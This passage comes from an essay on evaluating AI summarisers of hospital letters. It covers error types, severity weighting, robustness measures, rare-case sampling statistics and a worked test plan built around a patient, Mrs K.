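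The wrong answers should also be plausible. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of questions about hospital discharge summaries, requires that at least one wrong option differ from the right one in a single clinical detail, such as whether a bacterium resists an antibiotic. For Mrs K., the options could include "Adrenaline relieved the swelling" and "Adrenaline did not relieve the swelling", whereas an option about a broken leg would be too easy to rule out.

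Clinicians who have read the full letter, and nothing written later, should decide which action counts as correct. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) found that scoring medical decisions against the patient's final diagnosis can reward choices that clinicians would reject given what was known at the time.

A language model could act as the receiver in thousands of cases at little cost. But it might fill in the missing detail from general knowledge, or share the summariser's assumptions about swollen tongues. Testers should therefore compare its answers with those of doctors on a sample of cases.

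*Information Satisfaction* (2026) asks a judge to rate how well a summary answers one person's question, given that person's background. The judge must ignore whether the summary is faithful. "Mrs K. had an allergic reaction" would answer a question about her diagnosis clearly and completely even if it were false, so this rating could only supplement a check of the facts.

### Scoring the errors

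Omissions, substitutions and hallucinations need separate scores because they have different remedies. The answer key should come from the source. A doctor's summary would be a misleading key because it can contain facts that aren't in the source. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split doctors' discharge summaries from 200 admissions into 33,522 facts. Only 18.8% had identifiable support in the earlier notes, which were all that the summarisers received. Much of the rest may be plans and judgements that the doctors added at discharge.

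A summariser that reproduced every supported fact would therefore seem to omit more than 80% of the key. Dua and colleagues avoid this by sorting supported and unsupported facts separately into matches, omissions and additions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, covered 2,091 of the 6,301 supported facts in the doctors' summaries, or 33%. This coverage rate is a much fairer measure of what the model lost, although some omitted facts may have been unimportant.

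Testers can tell substitutions from hallucinations by adapting the labels in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), which separate facts that contradict the source (such as "allergic reaction" in the bad summary of Mrs K.'s letter) from facts that lack support (such as the auto-injector). A contradiction is a substitution if the replacement is more common than the original. Changing "possible" to "confirmed" should have its own label, because the right diagnosis appears in both texts.

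The severity of an error matters as much as its type. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) has raters judge whether omitted information would prompt someone to act. A specialist's request that the family doctor order a bone scan would count, whereas news that the specialist has already ordered it would only be useful to know. But a summary with just one serious omission gets a 3 on the five-point scale, so a summary that left out only the warning against ACE inhibitors would still get a middle score.

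Asgari and colleagues, who tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in the study of consultation notes described earlier, combined the likelihood of an error with the harm it could do. They rated harm on a scale from inconvenience to the death of several patients. Medical device manufacturers assess risk in a similar way.

This approach can still hide failures on rare patients. An error is classed as very low likelihood if it occurs in under 1% of cases. If a summariser failed every patient in a group that makes up 1 in 2,000 cases, the error would occur in 0.05% of cases and fall into this lowest class. Testers should assess likelihood within each stratum.

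### Same average, different answers

A system can also change its behaviour on many cases without changing its average score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four standard test sets. They ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, on eight models that used little or no reasoning. The overall accuracy of GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any set, and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1, but accuracy on individual questions changed much more.

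If $\Delta_i$ is the accuracy on question *i* with the added text minus the accuracy without it, the usual average change over *N* questions is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i$. Gains and losses cancel in this sum. The researchers therefore also calculated the instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

The third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on 10 of 100 questions, rises from 40% to 90% on another 10, and stays the same on the rest. The average change is 0, the instability is 10 points and the worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

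The table gives the results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 looks perfectly stable by the first measure, yet it lost about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

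Chance alone would produce some instability. If a summariser keeps a warning in 90% of its attempts, two batches of ten attempts will differ by 10 percentage points on average, even if the letter is unchanged. The researchers estimated this effect by resampling the runs that had no added text, and subtracted it from the figures in the table.

The affected questions differed almost entirely between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A list of letters that confuse one summariser may therefore be little use for testing another. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning made it much steadier, but raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst losses further.

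These tests used questions with one right answer, and a real hospital letter would not have 10,000 invented words in front of it. However, random web pages also had an effect, as did passages of only ten tokens. For the foreign-material stratum, testers should summarise each letter several times with the insertion and several times without it, then report both the average effect and the number of letters whose summaries lost a warning.

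### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a summariser makes no serious error on *n* rare letters. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model makes no errors on 300 letters, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

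Small tests give little evidence that failures are rare. Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 to 0 with their best prompts for structured output, and they say that error rates below those of human note-takers are achievable. But each experiment covered only 25 consultations, and finding no failures in 25 is compatible with a true failure rate of 11%. All the researchers worked for a company that develops such software, which is another reason to want a larger, independent test.

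The 300 letters must also be independent. Testing on ten rewordings each of 30 letters shows much more about how the model handles those 30 patients than about how it would handle a new one.

If the stratum makes up 1 in 2,000 letters, a random sample would need about 600,000 letters to contain 300 of them. Testers can instead search the archive for rare letters and deliberately include too many, which statisticians call enriched sampling. They then have to correct for the enrichment. The overall error rate is

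$$\hat{p} = \sum_s w_s\,\hat{p}_s$$

where $w_s$ is the share of stratum *s* among all letters and $\hat{p}_s$ is the error rate measured in it.

Suppose testers find 30 errors in 3,000 ordinary letters (1%) and 36 in 300 rare ones (12%). Pooling them gives 66 errors in 3,300 letters, or 2%, which describes neither group. If rare letters make up 0.05% of the letters the model handles in use, the correct overall rate is 0.9995 × 1% + 0.0005 × 12%, or about 1.006%. This is almost the same as the rate for ordinary letters, so the test report should also give the 12% rate for rare ones.

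### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures may be so rare that even enrichment finds none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One approach, importance sampling, is a more general form of enrichment. It draws inputs *x* from a distribution *q* that makes the failure more likely than the real distribution *p* does, then gives each input the weight *p(x)/q(x)*:

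$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]$ is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. If a kind of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in reality, each failure on it has a weight of 1/1,000.

Another approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of a failure. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores on random inputs, then uses that distribution to estimate how often the model would produce the rare output. To check both approaches, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but limited each method to 65,536 model runs. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

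This method is not ready for use on hospital letters. It was tested on models with one to four layers, using input tokens chosen independently of each other, and a "failure" was a single output token. In a real letter the words depend on each other, and testers have to read the whole summary to tell whether it omits a warning. The method also addresses a different problem, since at a 12% error rate testers can easily find failures once they have the rare letters.

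### Testing the safeguards on the same letters

The hospital will probably combine its summariser with a detector for unusual inputs, a rule for when to decline to summarise, and an automatic quality score. Good results on ordinary letters are weak evidence of how well any of these will work on unusual ones.

Testers can report how many letters in each stratum the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary letters. For the rule for declining, they need two figures per stratum, the share of letters declined and the error rate among the summaries still shown, because a system that declines everything makes no errors. If the system declines 30 of the 300 rare letters, including 6 of the 36 with bad summaries, the error rate among the summaries shown falls only from 12% to 11%, and 24 patients lose a good summary.

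A quality score should fall when testers put a known error into a good summary, and barely change when they only reword it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) presents a new method for detecting omissions that shows why both checks are necessary. The method replaces a fact in the source with a similar false one, such as "three quarters" with "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and stay about the same if it doesn't.

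Researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair included the chosen fact. With four older open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.76–0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only compared texts. When the researchers replaced facts other than the chosen one, the AUROC fell almost to chance, so the score did respond to the right part of the source. But the score also responded when they only reworded the chosen fact. After they subtracted this effect, the AUROC was only 0.59–0.62.

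Without the rewording check, the method would have looked much better than it is. Like the fact lists described earlier, the method also works only for facts that someone has named in advance.

### A test plan for Mrs K.'s letter

The following plan uses invented error rates. The system summarises emergency letters for family doctors. The stratum contains the letters, about 1 in 2,000, in which the standard treatment failed or would be dangerous.

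1. The testers search three years of archives from hospitals that together write 200,000 such letters a year. This yields about 300 rare letters, one of which is Mrs K.'s. They add 3,000 ordinary letters at random.
2. Clinicians write a twin for each rare letter, in which a common detail replaces the rare one.
3. The system summarises all 3,600 letters. Two clinicians check each summary against its source, and a senior colleague settles disagreements.
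4. For a sample of the pairs, family doctors who see only the summary decide on treatment.
5. The testers run the detector, the rule for declining and the quality score on the same letters.

Asgari and colleagues paid their reviewers £5 per note. At that rate, having two reviewers read each of 3,600 summaries would cost £36,000. A group of hospitals could afford this, though long letters would probably cost more.

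Suppose the system gets 36 of the 300 rare letters wrong and 3 of their twins, but never both letters in a pair. If rarity made no difference, the 39 errors should divide about evenly, and a split of 36 to 3 would be extremely unlikely. The estimated error rate on rare letters is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 16%.

The twins show whether rarity matters, but they are edited versions of unusual letters, so the error rate for ordinary letters should come from the random sample. The system fails on 30 of the 3,000 letters in that sample, or 1%.

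To compare the harm, suppose that errors on ordinary letters have a severity of 1, like a wrong date, and those on rare letters have a severity of 100, like a dangerous prescription. The expected harm per letter is the sum, over strata, of share × error rate × severity. For a million letters, this gives:

| | Ordinary letters | Rare letters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 999,500 | 500 |
| Error rate | 1% | 12% |
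| Errors | 9,995 | 60 |
| Severity of each error | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 9,995 | 6,000 |

The stratum contains one letter in 2,000 but accounts for 37.5% of the expected harm. Halving the error rate on rare letters would prevent only 30 errors in a million letters, too few to notice on an ordinary benchmark, but it would remove nearly a fifth of the harm.

### Established practice and new proposals

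Existing tests include many of these parts, but few tests combine them. Neither Min and colleagues nor Asgari and colleagues report a separate error rate for rare cases. The table shows which parts of the plan have a precedent.

| Part of the plan | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for omissions and invented content | Established | Min and colleagues |
| Grades of severity | Established in clinical studies | Asgari and colleagues |
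| The 3/*n* bound, enriched sampling and reweighting | Established statistics | Wu and Hilton, for reweighting |
| Pairs that differ in one detail | Used in research | Liu and colleagues |
| Questions with nearly identical options | Used in research | *EHRNote-ChatQA* |
| Pairs that contrast a rare detail with a common one | Proposal | |
| Treatment decisions from the summary alone, scored in pairs | Proposal | |
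| Numerical weights for severity | Proposal | |
| Detector, rule for declining and quality score on the same strata | Proposal | |

The proposals mostly combine familiar methods in new ways. Nobody seems to have tried the whole plan on a summariser, so its cost and how well it would predict real harm are unknown.

### Objections

The strata describe kinds of difficulty, so the testers don't need to list particular unusual cases in advance, which nobody could do. For example, the stratum "the standard treatment failed" covers diseases that the testers have never heard of. Clinicians outside the project could also contribute letters that the developers haven't seen, and the hospital could add every serious error it discovers after launch.

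The random sample offers limited protection against unforeseen problems. Even if the 3,000 ordinary letters reveal no severe error of an unexpected kind, such errors could still occur in up to 0.1% of letters. At a severity of 100, that would be 100,000 units of harm in a million letters, six times the total in the table. A good result is therefore evidence about the strata tested, but it can't certify that a system is safe.

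Severity weights are also open to dispute. The rare stratum accounts for 37.5% of the harm at a weight of 100, 11% at a weight of 20, and 86% at a weight of 1,000. The two groups of letters contribute equally at a weight of about 167. Testers should publish the unweighted error rates and show the result for several weights, so that readers can substitute their own. Clinicians and patients should agree on the main weights before anyone sees the results. An unweighted error rate is also a choice of weights, because it counts a wrong date and a fatal prescription equally.

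The most serious practical objection is that synthetic cases, which testers will need whenever real ones are too few, may not pose the difficulties intended. A clinician reviewed 24 of the records edited by Liu and colleagues and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be the kind of unsupported suggestion the researchers had intended. The researchers had chosen the diagnoses by how often billing codes occur together, which is a crude guide to what a doctor would find odd. The scribe audit described earlier also found fewer errors in consultations with planted difficulties than in recorded conversations, so invented cases may be too easy.

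The plan starts from real letters and changes one detail in each. A clinician who doesn't know the purpose of an edit could reject any version that no colleague would plausibly have written. If testers also need entirely invented letters, they can compare the system's error rates on those and on the real letters in the same stratum. An error rate of 3% on the invented letters and 12% on the real ones would show that the invented letters are too easy. The testers should then rely on the real letters, even if there are only 50.
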